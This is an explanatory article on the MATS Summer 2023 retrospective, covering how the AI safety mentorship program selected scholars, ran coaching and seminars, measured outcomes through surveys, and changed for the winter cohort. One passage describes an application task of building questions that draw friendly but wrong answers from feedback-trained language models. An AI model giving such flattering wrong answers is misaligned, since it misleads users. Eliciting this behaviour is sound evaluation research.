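# The MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective: what one cohort showed about training alignment researchers

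## How the program worked in summer 2023

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, or MATS, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers who mentor them. It was previously called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it jointly with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In summer 2023, 60 scholars worked under 15 mentors in the program's fourth cohort.

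AI alignment researchers try to make the goals, values and behavior of AI systems match what the people who build or operate them intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most current work deals only with behavior because scientists still understand little about what goals, if any, today's systems have.

The staff who ran the program wrote the main account of that summer, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), which describes the program and tries to measure what it did for its scholars. Rocket Drew and Juan Gil contributed most of the report. Ryan Kidd managed and edited it with help from Christian Smith, and Laura Vaughan and McKenna Fitzgerald worked on the coaching data. The six posted it on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, on 1 December 2023, and on the Effective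 Altruism Forum within the hour. They first called it a "postmortem", but changed this to "retrospective" after readers objected that the word suggested a failure. An audio version, Rocket's *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (2023), keeps the old title.

### What MATS was trying to do

MATS aims to get more people doing AI safety research, whether at existing organizations, at new ones they found, or on their own. It supplies funding, housing, offices, training and logistics, so that senior researchers can take on students and give them little besides time. In return, the mentors get research assistance and practice at supervising.

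The organizers had set out their reasoning more fully a year earlier, in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. They believed many capable people stayed out of the field for mundane reasons: they knew no one who could mentor them, had no peers to talk research with, lacked money, or could not take the risk. They also thought the field had no settled paradigm, so they wanted to back many research agendas that were unlikely to fail together.

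Rocket and colleagues name three abilities that MATS selects for and tries to develop. Depth is thorough knowledge of one specialist area, with enough technical skill to do new work in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations and agendas, and knowledge of results from neighboring subjects. Taste is judgment about research, such as which assumption to question, what to try first and when to give up on a line of work.

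When a reader asked which research from the program was most valuable, the staff replied that they expected more value from scholars' later careers than from anything written during the summer. Some mentors put less emphasis on output and had their scholars change direction often to develop their research taste. By that standard, a scholar could leave Berkeley without a paper and still be a success, so the cohort was hard to judge only three months after the Research Phase ended.

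### Getting in

People applied to streams, which were groups of scholars working under one mentor or mentoring team. Most mentors set their own application questions. *SERI MATS*, the April 2023 call for applications, described an ideal applicant who knew the field about as well as a graduate of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, had done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, and strongly wanted a career in alignment. Answers to the mentors' questions and earlier research experience counted most. The organizers warned that the questions could be quite hard, and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

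Some of the questions were small research projects. One mentor asked applicants to spend two to four hours using language models to build a set of questions that would draw friendly but wrong answers from models trained on human feedback. Applicants then had to record themselves for another two to four hours while they tested models on the set and plotted how performance changed with model size. They got bonus points if larger models did worse. Another mentor asked for about ten hours of work, and at most 20, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations. That mentor didn't expect applicants to solve the problem or have any background in the subject.

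Of 461 applicants, 69 (about 15%) got into the first phase. The acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 31% depending on the mentor, and one mentor accepted nobody because they found no application good enough.

Rocket and colleagues give two reasons for making the application this hard. They believe that impact is long-tailed, meaning that a few scholars will account for most of the good a cohort does. If so, the application has to separate excellent candidates from good ones, which easy questions cannot do. They also regard mentor time as the main bottleneck, so admitting a weak scholar takes hours away from a strong one. In 2022, the organizers had accepted that this policy might exclude strong applicants: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." The staff also acknowledge that the tasks deter some promising people from applying at all.

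The belief about the long tail was still mostly untested in 2023. When a reader suggested that the top one to five scholars might produce most of the impact, the staff called this plausible and said they wanted to investigate it. Even if it is true, hard tasks help only to the extent that they pick out the right people. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* has since examined this for later cohorts by comparing application data with the ratings mentors gave afterwards.

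Sixty of the 69 went on to the Research Phase, 50 of them in person and 10 remotely. Most of those who did not continue had trained under two mentors, who decided mainly on performance in a research sprint at the end of training. Someone considering an application had complained under the April call that people could clear a whole summer for MATS and learn only near the end of training that they had no place. Rocket and colleagues reply that both mentors had told their trainees the odds beforehand, and that the trainees valued a guaranteed month with the mentor. They quote Jay Bailey, who had trained in the previous cohort under Neel Nanda, a mentor in mechanistic interpretability, but had not reached the in-person phase. Bailey found the experience useful for deciding what to do next. A quote from one former trainee, chosen by the staff, is limited evidence, but the advance warning does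 answer much of the complaint.

Thirty-three scholars then applied to the Extension Phase, and the MATS executive team accepted 25. The team based its decisions mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for a written research plan, and whether the scholar had already won independent funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. It treated such a grant as an outside opinion on the research, although Open Philanthropy was not fully independent of MATS because it also funded part of the program.

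| Stage | Dates | Where | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 8 April to 7 May 2023 | Online | 461 applicants |
| Training Phase | 5 to 30 June 2023 | Remote | 69 |
| Research Phase | 10 July to 1 September 2023 | Berkeley; 10 remote | 60 |
| Extension Phase | 18 September 2023 to 1 January 2024 | London, Berkeley and remote | 25 of 33 applicants |

The cohort's education was more mixed than the call for applications might suggest. Among scholars, 37% had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% had a master's degree or were working toward one, and 23% had a PhD or were working toward one (13% had finished it). About 30% were students, and 12% had no degree yet. Mentors evidently did not treat postgraduate research as a strict requirement.

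### Mentors and places

Prospective mentors filled in a form, which the MATS executive team reviewed. The team considered how much each applicant's agenda might reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, how much the field would learn from exploring it, how much research and mentoring experience the applicant had, and what they would do without MATS. It also considered how its support would shape the wider field. It treated the mentors as a portfolio, in which some choices could fail without harming the rest.

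Ten of the 15 mentors had taught in the previous cohort: Jesse Clifton, Owain Evans, Vivek Hebbar, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger, Victoria Krakovna, Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Alex Turner and John Wentworth. The newcomers were Ethan Perez, Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, Jeffrey Ladish and Claudia Shi.

The staff told a reader that they had turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor. By the winter of 2024–25, according to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 prospective mentors were asking for 223 scholars in a cohort of about 80. The harder decision in 2023 was how many scholars each mentor should get. Funding limited the total, so the executive team allocated places by estimating how much one more scholar would add under each mentor, up to the maximum that the mentor had named. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar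 might add more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

If the budget made some mentors take fewer scholars than they had offered to, then some mentor time went unused for lack of money. That doesn't quite fit the argument for hard filtering, which treats mentor time as the scarce resource. Probably money limited some mentors and time limited others. Places were scarce either way, so there was still a case for choosing carefully. The staff also said that their funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors, and that they were looking for other donors so they could support more speculative research.

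### From training to extension

In the Training Phase, scholars read what their mentors assigned and took Alignment 201, a course with four discussion sessions. About a quarter of the scholars went to no sessions and only about 15% went to all four, probably because many mentors had set their own reading and some had told scholars to give the course lower priority. The organizers had promised in 2022 to be very flexible about mentors' wishes, which made it hard to run a common curriculum. MATS replaced the course for the next cohort, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

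For the eight weeks of the Research Phase, most scholars worked in an office next to Constellation, a Berkeley workplace where some of the mentors and visiting speakers were based. According to the April call, applicants could expect one to two hours a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. About a quarter of scholars reported total creative control over their research direction, about a quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between. Half had mentors who discussed only the outline of a project, while the other half had mentors who also discussed the details of carrying it out. Mentors also fell into two groups by how much time they spent communicating with scholars, but those who spent more time did not reliably go into more detail. Scholars in the same cohort could therefore have quite different experiences, which an average over all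 60 hides.

Alongside the research, MATS ran 23 seminars with outside speakers, nine workshops, weekly sessions of five-minute talks and a career fair. A Community Manager helped with conflicts and with emotional or medical problems.

Halfway through, every scholar had to hand in a Scholar Research Plan describing a threat model (a way in which AI could cause serious harm), a theory of change for addressing it, and a concrete project with measurable goals and a schedule. One staff member and seven MATS alumni graded the plans against a rubric. The exercise was meant to teach research strategy and inform decisions about the Extension Phase, and many scholars reused the text in grant applications. The phase ended with a day-long symposium where scholars gave ten-minute talks to their peers and members of the Berkeley AI safety community. Peer reviewers marked the talks out of 100, with 50 points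 for "What", 30 for "Why" and 20 for "Style".

The Extension Phase gave scholars about three and a half more months, with less structure and, for most, less time with their mentors. MATS expected them to turn their projects into a publication, usually their first, and to plan their next job. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, sixteen worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research office that MATS's leaders co-founded that September. Two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely.

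### Coaching apart from evaluation

Mentors had little time and spent most of it on technical questions. MATS therefore employed five coaches, called Scholar Support, to help scholars choose and finish projects, work productively, plan their careers, and get along with mentors and collaborators. Meetings were optional, and the coaches did not share what scholars told them with anyone who evaluated scholars, including mentors.

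Kidd had argued for this kind of separation in December 2022, in *Air-gapping evaluation and support*. Supporters look for a person's flaws in order to help, but evaluators use them to judge the person, so someone with a private difficulty has good reason to hide it from an evaluator and then gets no help with it. Evaluators could promise not to hold such difficulties against anyone, but Kidd thought that would be hard to enforce convincingly. Kidd thought it worked better to give the two jobs to different people and tell everyone that information does not pass between them, except where it might prevent harm to others.

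The argument applied to MATS, where a mentor's endorsement helped decide who got an extension and could also reach grantmakers. A scholar who was stuck, or who had procrastinated for two weeks, might well have kept it from their mentor. But the coaches and the executive team worked for the same organization, so the arrangement depended on scholars taking the staff at their word. The arrangement also kept useful information from mentors. One reader suggested giving them anonymized figures on how often scholars ran into particular problems, and MATS itself loosened the rule for the next cohort.

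### How MATS measured the result

Scholars answered surveys at the start and end of the Research Phase. The staff measured change in some areas, such as knowledge of the field, professional contacts and obstacles to a career, by asking the same question both times and calculating the difference. Scholars could not see their earlier answers. The staff had not asked about technical skill at the start, so at the end they asked scholars to rate their improvement relative to the summer they would have had without MATS. This imagined comparison was the closest thing to a control group. Several other surveys were optional, and some received few responses.

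Mentors rated their scholars from 1 to 10 on depth, breadth, taste and motivation, and on how strongly they wanted the research to continue. The staff described points on the scales. For taste, a 5 meant a scholar who could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and a 10 meant someone who could lead a research team. Mentors still applied their own standards, and not all of them responded. The rest of the evidence came from grades for research plans and symposium talks.

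For several of the ratings Rocket and colleagues report both an average and a Net Promoter Score (NPS), a measure that companies use for customer loyalty. It comes from a question about how likely someone is to recommend a thing, on a scale that runs up to 10:

NPS = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 6 or below

Answers of 7 and 8 count toward neither group, and the score can range from −100 to +100. Cohorts with the same average answer can have very different scores. If ten scholars all answer 8, the average is 8 and the NPS is 0. If five answer 9 and five answer 7, the average is still 8, but the NPS is 50.

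## What scholars and mentors reported

At the end of the Research Phase, staff asked scholars how likely they were to recommend MATS to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 8.9 out of 10, and nobody answered below 6. Rocket and colleagues report both an average and a Net Promoter Score (NPS) for four other ratings.

| Who answered | What they rated | Average out of 10 | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|
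| Scholars | Likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 | 69 |
| Mentors | Support for a scholar's research continuing | 8.1 | 38 |
| Scholars | Their mentor | 8.0 | 29 |
| Scholars who used it | Likelihood of recommending Scholar Support | 7.9 | 28 |
| Scholars | The Alignment 201 course | 6.8 | −18 |

Scholars gave Alignment 201 a low score, which is mildly reassuring about the other scores because it shows they were willing to criticize. They disagreed about what was wrong with the course. One found the discussions too basic, another wanted a slower pace, and a third struggled to fit the course around a mentor's demands. Several credited their facilitator with much of what they got out of it.

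A high recommendation score is still weak evidence of learning. Scholars had free housing, an office among other researchers and, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a stipend of $40 an hour. They might recommend the program for those benefits even if it hadn't made them better researchers.

Mentorship was the center of the program, and 61% of scholars said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. One scholar put the mentor's share at 90% and another at 10%. Many scholars rated their mentor highly but gave a low share because they also valued their peers and the Berkeley research community. The percentages are rough. Rocket and colleagues quote two nearly identical comments that praise help on everything from linear algebra to research direction, but one came with a share of 65% and the other with 40%. Perhaps two teammates wrote the comment together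 and disagreed about the number.

After controlling for how highly scholars rated their mentors, the staff also found that scholars who gave mentors more of the credit were more likely to say they would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organization. The staff infer that people who already had connections in the field gained less from meeting others in Berkeley. That is plausible, but they give no effect sizes, and a search through many survey answers from at most 60 people will turn up some associations by chance.

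### Skills, knowledge and judgment

Scholars rated their improvement in technical skill at 7.2 on average, on a scale where 1 meant no improvement compared with the summer they would otherwise have had and 10 meant "significant improvement". On two questions about research taste, they gave an average of 6.9 (7.0 in the report's summary) for how much MATS had improved their ability to iterate independently on a research direction, and 5.9 for how much they had improved at developing a theory of change.

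On all three scales, the lowest answer meant no improvement or no change. A scholar who would have learned more elsewhere could not report that, so the average was bound to come out positive. "Significant" is also a modest label for the top of a scale. The answers suggest that most scholars felt they had learned something extra, but they don't show clearly how much. In the comments, one scholar described going from very rudimentary machine learning skills to those of a reasonable researcher, while another had mainly gained the confidence to state hypotheses.

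Scholars rated their breadth of knowledge at the start and end of the Research Phase, and the staff compared the ratings. A 10 meant the scholar could talk to a researcher from any major alignment organization and come across as fluent in its agenda. The average rose by 1.75 points. Two scholars' ratings fell by a point, and the staff suggested that they had answered inconsistently or had realized how little they had known at the start. A reader who had been through MATS offered a simpler explanation, that these scholars might really have known less by the end. The program had led this reader to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely.

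The staff agreed that forgetting was a plausible explanation, because scholars had answered the first survey right after finishing Alignment 201, a course designed for breadth. The average gain of 1.75 therefore leaves out whatever scholars learned from the course, and may understate how much the whole program added to their breadth.

Scholars rated themselves lowest on theory of change. The average Scholar Research Plan scored 74 out of 100, and here too scholars tended to lose the most points on theory of change, along with the threat model. They did better at describing what they would do. Some of the lost points reflect a lack of effort, because scholars who already had funding or did not want an extension sometimes neglected the plan, and some mentors told them to put their research first. The symposium talks averaged 86, but peers gave the marks. Nobody had graded similar work at the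 start, so neither average can show improvement.

### Contacts and career obstacles

At the start and end of the program, scholars estimated how many professionals in the alignment community they would feel comfortable asking for advice or support, such as half an hour of career advice. Their estimates rose by a median of 4.5. They also estimated how many people they could approach about collaborating on a research project. The summary gives that increase as 5 "on average", while the body gives an average of 6.0. The summary may have used a median without saying so, as it did for professional contacts.

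Individual answers were noisy. The standard deviations were 6.2 for contacts and 6.8 for collaborators, larger than the typical gains. One scholar's estimate fell from 30 contacts to 20, which the staff attributed to inconsistent estimates. Another scholar went from 0 to 999 on both questions, explaining that they now felt able to message anyone, and the staff left them out of the charts. If an estimate can change by 10 in eight weeks through inconsistency, a gain of four or five is weak evidence about any one person. The cohort median is more reliable because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

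Scholars also named the obstacles between them and a successful career in alignment research, most of which became less common over the summer. The clearest improvement was in their confidence about writing grant proposals, which they rated in a separate question. At the start, 70% felt unconfident or very unconfident, and by the end, 80% felt confident or very confident. In between, they wrote their research plans, and a grantmaker from the Long-Term Future Fund held a workshop for them.

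Software engineering experience and publication record became more common obstacles during the program. By the end, publication record was the most common obstacle, named by 75% of scholars. Rocket and colleagues suggest that scholars had underestimated these obstacles at first, had noticed them only after clearing others, or had switched to careers that required more engineering experience or publications. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that publication record became a less common obstacle during the next cohort. The staff took this to mean that the summer scholars had more often changed direction repeatedly or done work they could not publish.

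Mentors who cared more about taste than output may have accepted this tradeoff. The survey also came before the Extension Phase, and eight weeks is a short time to write a first paper.

### The 94% figure

Mentors answered the question "how strongly do you support the scholar's research continuing?" for each scholar. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, a 5 that they were on the fence, and a 1 that they would be fine with it stopping. The average was 8.1, and Rocket and colleagues write in their summary that mentors rated their enthusiasm at 7 or higher for 94% of scholars.

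Vaniver, a reader on LessWrong, asked how many scholars had received a 9 or 10. Vaniver argued that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure sounded more like 6% of scholars failing than 94% succeeding. The staff replied that 18% had received a 10 and 28% a 9. Another reader thought the combined 46% was a good result, but that the summary seemed to oversell it. This reader said that people tend to inflate their scores even on a scale where 5 is average.

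One mentor then explained that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and had felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was very obviously justified. This changed the second reader's view slightly, but they still wanted the staff to report plain averages. During the exchange, the staff found that their chart had cut off the 10s and replaced it. They also added several mentor ratings they had left out to keep the report short, but kept the 94% line in the summary.

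Vaniver's cutoffs come from customer surveys, whereas this scale had its own labels. A 7 is two points above "on the fence", so the figure shows that mentors leaned toward continuing the research of nearly everyone they rated, but not that they were enthusiastic about nearly everyone, as most people would take the summary to mean. The mentor's comment supports a more generous reading of 7s and 8s, but it describes one person's habits, and other mentors may have given an 8 to anyone who was doing fine.

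The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 46% received a 9 or 10 and 6% received a 6 or below, the NPS should be 40, but the staff reported 38. Assuming that each scholar had one rating, 50 is the only total up to 60 that gives 18%, 28% and 94% after rounding, with nine 10s, fourteen 9s and three ratings of 6 or below. Each rating is then worth two percentage points, so the discrepancy amounts to one rating, perhaps one that the staff corrected between calculations, and is too small to matter. A total of 50 also suggests that about ten scholars had no rating, which fits the staff's remark that some mentors did not respond.

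The added ratings look generous. Mentors gave scholars an average of 7.0 for technical skill, on a scale where 5 meant average for a researcher in that domain and 10 meant world class. They gave 7.1 for taste, where 7 meant that the scholar could usually find and pursue good research directions independently. Understanding of other organizations' agendas averaged 6.7, and motivation to achieve good outcomes from AI averaged 8.9. Taken literally, the technical scores mean that the typical scholar was already more skilled than the average researcher in their domain. That is possible in such a selective cohort, but inflated scoring probably explains part of it. If the executive team used these ratings to choose scholars for the Extension Phase, mentors who wanted to keep a scholar also had a reason to give high scores.

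The staff were less positive about the cohort than the 94% figure implies. In their lessons for future programs, they wrote that some scholars were unlikely to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified these people. Both judgments can be right, because a mentor may want a promising project to continue while doubting that the scholar will have an important career.

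### What the coaching was worth

Of the 60 scholars, 49 met with Scholar Support at least once, and 35 did so more than once. Ten scholars accounted for half of the 160 hours. In written feedback from 28 users, the most common benefits were career advice and help deciding which tasks to do first.

The staff tried to estimate the dollar value of this coaching, using a question from the productivity coach Lynette Bye's 2020 review of her own work. They asked users how large a grant they would have needed instead of the meetings to be equally happy. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One scholar answered $40,000. When the staff checked, the scholar confirmed the figure and listed benefits including help with choosing a project, career advice and support during difficulties.

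A companion question makes it possible to estimate how much this one answer matters. Users reported gaining a total of 658 productive hours from the coaching, with a mean of 22, which implies about 30 respondents. If 30 people also answered the question about money, then:

658 ÷ 22 ≈ 30 respondents

30 × $3,705 = $111,150 in total

($111,150 − $40,000) ÷ 29 ≈ $2,450

One scholar's $40,000 answer supplies more than a third of the total value, and leaving it out lowers the mean by about a third. The remaining mean is still more than three times the median, so a few other scholars must also have given large figures. The $40,000 answer could still be accurate, since coaching could well matter enormously to a few people and little to the rest. But a mean that depends so heavily on one person's guess about a hypothetical grant is a poor guide to what the next cohort would gain.

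The staff treated extreme answers inconsistently. They kept the $40,000 answer in the mean but left two others out of their charts: the jump to 999 contacts and a 1,000% improvement in mental health that one scholar credited to the Community Manager. The median scholar reported no gain in productive hours and a 2% improvement in mental health from the Community Manager's help, although the cohort's gains totaled 202 hours.

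The summary also says "the average scholar" gained 22 productive hours from Scholar Support, but this is the mean only for users who answered the question. If the other 19 or so users gained nothing, the mean across all 49 would be about 13 hours. The median among those who answered was 8 hours, or roughly one working day over the eight weeks.

The answers to two simpler questions are better evidence for employing coaches. In one, 35% of respondents said their mentor, given more time, could have provided little or none of the coaching's value, 50% said some and 15% said nearly all. In the other, 55% thought their mentor probably or definitely would not have given them more time if they had asked. Both results depend on scholars' guesses about their mentors, but one extreme reply could not change the percentages much.

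### The summer without MATS

Half of the scholars said that without MATS they might have done independent research, 46% that they might have studied on their own, and 41% that they might have worked at a tech company (they could choose more than one answer). Thirteen scholars, including ten students, would probably have done research under a mentor anyway. One scholar would have interned remotely with the same mentor, in what they thought would have been a much worse environment. Another would have been helping to make AI models more capable.

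An optional survey asked scholars to compare their summer at MATS with the one they would have had otherwise. Nine said that without MATS they would have spent their time "somewhat less usefully", and eight said "much less usefully". Those 17 were all who answered, or 28% of the cohort, and scholars who enjoyed the summer may have been more likely to respond than those who felt they had wasted it.

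MATS had no comparison group. Talented people usually learn something from eight weeks of full-time research wherever they do it, and the before-and-after ratings cannot separate this from the effect of the program. The question on technical skill was meant to address this, but scholars had to estimate how much they would have learned if they had spent the summer differently, and they answered just after giving up that alternative for MATS. A survey of applicants who narrowly missed a place would have given a rough comparison, although the mentors had presumably chosen the stronger candidates.

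Scholars rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0088). Rocket and colleagues cautioned that the difference might reflect which researchers lived near Berkeley and which scholars chose to attend. The same caution applies to the whole program, since both the mentors and the scholars had chosen to be there.

Scholars also had some reason to be polite, since the same organization was choosing people for the Extension Phase. The staff went back to the person who had answered $40,000, so they evidently knew who had given which answer on at least that survey. Scholars may still have answered honestly, as the scores for Alignment 201 suggest, but anonymous answers would have been stronger evidence.

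### What it cost

One reader, who was evaluating the cost-effectiveness of projects, asked roughly how much the summer cohort had cost in total, excluding the extension. No one had replied by June 2026.

On a fundraising page on the donation site Manifund, MATS put the cost of taking one scholar through the entire program at about $35,000, for a cohort of the same size. That gives a rough total of $2.1 million, excluding staff time. This figure may include the Extension Phase, which the reader had wanted to exclude.

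Grant records suggest a similar scale. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort through AI Safety Support, which offered scholars their stipends. It also recommended $428,942 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a grant that Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) dates to June 2023. The two grants total about $1.67 million, or nearly $28,000 per scholar. The full budget was probably larger, because donors connected with the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed.

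Coaching is the only benefit in the surveys with a dollar value, about $111,000 for the roughly 30 scholars who answered. MATS left the main cost of coaching, the coaches' time, out of the $35,000, so nobody outside the program can compare even this benefit with its cost.

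## How the program changed after the report

Rocket and colleagues ended their report with eight lessons, but MATS had little time to act on them. The next cohort, of 63 scholars, began its Research Phase on 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the report came out. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the number of mentors as 20 in its summary and 23 in the body.

| Lesson from summer 2023 | What MATS did in winter 2023–24 |
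|---|---|
| Filter applicants better | Paid for programming tests for some applicants and described each mentor's working style on its website |
| Give more technical support | Held a workshop on experiments with language models; no mention of the technical office hours it had considered |
| Support professional development beyond mentorship | Ran weekly strategy discussions with reading lists, and workshops on theories of change and burnout |
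| Help mentors manage research | Replaced most of Scholar Support with Research Management |
| Hold fewer seminars | Held 12 with guest speakers instead of 23 |
| Communicate better with scholars | No specific change on record, though research managers passed on news and deadlines |
| Improve internal systems | Little on record, though surveys now measured more skills at both the start and the end |
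| Put social events early | Ran socials and outings; no word on whether they came earlier |

The staff thought 23 seminars had been too many because attendance was low. They planned 12 to 16 for the winter and held 12. Scholars partly made up for the reduction by inviting their own speakers and running workshops. In optional surveys, they rated the seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average. A third of the ratings came from people who found the seminar better than expected, and 23% came from people who found it worse.

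### A programming test for applicants

To filter applicants better, the staff relied mainly on a test of software engineering skill, which took mentors a lot of effort to assess themselves. At the suggestion of Ethan Perez, a mentor, MATS hired CodeSignal, a company that runs programming tests, to test applicants to streams that did machine learning experiments. The test covered general programming ability, not experience with machine learning.

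MATS could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application before deciding who should take one. The test therefore saved them less work than it could have. One mentor spent time picking people for a coding interview, then heard that MATS wanted to use interviews only where really necessary, and none took place.

Among accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score of 600 on the programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors presumably saw the scores before they chose, so the gap may only mean that they preferred good programmers. To find out whether good programmers did better research, MATS would have had to compare the scores with scholars' later work.

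Mentors also used their own judgment. They turned down some applicants with perfect scores, and two mentors picked a disproportionate share of the accepted scholars with lower scores. One of the two rejected a perfect scorer and a near-perfect one, and said in a later survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

About 15% of the 429 winter applicants reached the Research Phase, compared with 13% of the 461 summer applicants, so any improvement had to come from choosing different people, not from admitting a smaller share. For summer 2024, MATS secured enough programming tests to screen applicants before mentors who needed engineers reviewed their applications. Such tests address only part of the staff's worry about weak candidates, since a strong programmer can still have poor research taste or leave the field.

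The other change to admissions took less effort. Each mentor wrote a statement about how they worked, so that applicants could avoid streams that would not suit them. One team at New York University told applicants to expect a one-hour meeting each week for each project, and replies to messages usually within 48 hours.

### From confidential coaching to reports for mentors

MATS tried a new kind of coaching in autumn 2023, during the summer cohort's Extension Phase. Its program coordinator in London held mandatory weekly meetings with each of Perez's scholars, whereas Scholar Support had been optional. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the scholar was using and needed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The coordinator summarized the answers in a weekly report to Perez.

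Perez said the notes added almost all the value of individual check-ins with scholars, and wished the arrangement had started sooner. The arrangement also let one staff member follow a whole stream. Under Scholar Support, two scholars with the same mentor might see different coaches, which made it hard to notice when they had the same problem.

MATS made Research Management its main form of coaching that winter. Of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones because of feedback that scholars had given the research manager. Another learned of small doubts and dissatisfactions this way and could address them at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have discovered them much later or not at all.

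Ryan Kidd had described this disadvantage in 2022, when he argued for keeping support separate from evaluation. One winter mentor liked getting updates from a research manager as a way to catch anything a scholar "doesn't say directly to me, but that I should know". The scholar might have had good reasons to keep quiet, since mentors' endorsements still helped decide who got an extension. The staff had said that research managers would share information only with the scholar's consent, but scholars can find it hard to refuse when a mentor expects a weekly report and may take a gap in it as bad news.

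However, scholars may worry about looking weak if they ask a mentor for help, whereas meeting a research manager doesn't suggest weakness if everyone has one by default. Some scholars clearly did confide in theirs. One valued having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas, and another was grateful for the emotional support given to a struggling member of their stream. MATS also kept its Community Manager for personal problems. In summer, the staff had called it essential to separate that role from evaluation, but in winter they promised this only "when appropriate". They published no figures on whether scholars had kept problems from their research managers, so it is hard to know what MATS lost by relaxing the rule.

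Scholars rated Research Management 7.9 out of 10, the same as Scholar Support, although the net promoter score fell from 28 to 23. The median scholar valued Research Management at $1,000, compared with $750 for Scholar Support, but the mean fell from $3,705 to $1,711. One answer of $40,000 had greatly raised the summer mean, so the drop is weak evidence about the quality of the coaching.

Mentors got a service that Scholar Support had not offered them. The median mentor valued it at $3,000, and mentors' valuations totaled $88,000, almost as much as the scholars' total of $95,810. The median mentor reported gaining only four productive hours over ten weeks, so the high valuations partly reflect how highly mentors value their time. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending the service at 7.7 on average, with a net promoter score of 7, and 40% of those who used it suggested that their research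 manager could have more research experience.

### From a course to discussion groups

MATS dropped Alignment 201 because of time constraints and scholars' feedback. The staff also thought that a course designed for remote students with varied backgrounds and career plans was unlikely to be the best one for MATS. Only Neel Nanda still ran a Training Phase before the program, and 10 of its 30 participants went on to the Research Phase.

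MATS replaced the course with a strategy curriculum, citing the summer scholars' weakness in explaining their theories of change. The curriculum had seven weekly discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, each with a reading list. Scholars discussed how artificial general intelligence might arise, how hard alignment is, what AI companies were doing and which government measures would reduce the risk. MATS enrolled all scholars by default but let them opt out.

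The median scholar attended four of the seven sessions. Among those asked, 51% wanted fewer discussions and another 5.7% wanted many fewer. One scholar said that the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. Another found the discussions basic for anyone who had read LessWrong, and many wanted stronger facilitation. The new groups took time away from research, whereas Alignment 201 had mostly taken time away from reading that mentors assigned before the program.

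Scholars' research plans give some reason to think the teaching helped. The median winter plan scored 32 out of 40 for theory of change and the same for planned activities, so the medians no longer showed the weakness that had prompted the new curriculum. The threat model section did slightly worse, at 15 out of 20. However, MATS had also redesigned the assignment around the Long-Term Future Fund's grant application and held a workshop on theories of change, and some of the graders were probably different. Any of these changes could have raised the scores.

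For the next cohort, the staff decided to let scholars opt in to the groups, hold more of the sessions early and give the facilitators better guidance. MATS also ran the groups for fewer weeks in summer 2024. Making the groups optional saves time for scholars who would gain little from them, but those with the weakest theories of change may also stay away.

### A lower stipend

MATS and AI Safety Support, the organization that paid the stipends, cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter program. The cut came from surveys after the summer program, not from the report's eight lessons. MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. Excluding that group, the average was $3,486 a month. The new rate of $4,800 a month would have been enough for 85% of the alumni surveyed.

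These surveys suffer from survivorship bias because they covered only alumni, which excluded anyone who had turned MATS down because of the money. The alumni also answered knowing how the program had turned out for them, which an applicant cannot know. The staff acknowledged both problems but pointed out that they would apply at any stipend. That is true, but it doesn't help estimate how many good applicants a lower stipend would put off. The staff knew of one person whom the new rate had deterred from applying. A survey of people who had considered applying, or had declined an offer, would have been more useful.

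According to the winter retrospective, the cut paid for about 18 more scholars. A rough check, counting only stipends for the Research Phase, gives a similar number:

63 scholars × $30 ÷ $40 ≈ 47 scholars at the old rate

63 − 47 = 16 extra places

Housing, food and office space also cost money, so the actual gain would be smaller if all these costs came out of one budget. Each scholar's total pay fell by less than the hourly rate did. The winter Research Phase lasted ten weeks instead of eight, so a scholar working 40 hours a week received $12,000, compared with $12,800 in summer.

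MATS's 2024 survey of alumni careers gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month. At 40 hours a week and four weeks a month, that is $30 an hour, the rate for the following winter. The summer rate of $40 an hour would have come to $6,400 a month. The staff probably used the winter rate by mistake.

The stipend has since gone back up. For summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it is offering $6,400 a month, which is $40 an hour again, although inflation has made that worth less than in 2023.

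### Comparing the two cohorts

Most of the winter ratings were as good as the summer ones or slightly better.

| Measure | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 (NPS 69) | 9.2 (NPS 74) |
| Scholars' rating of their mentor | 8.0 | 8.1 |
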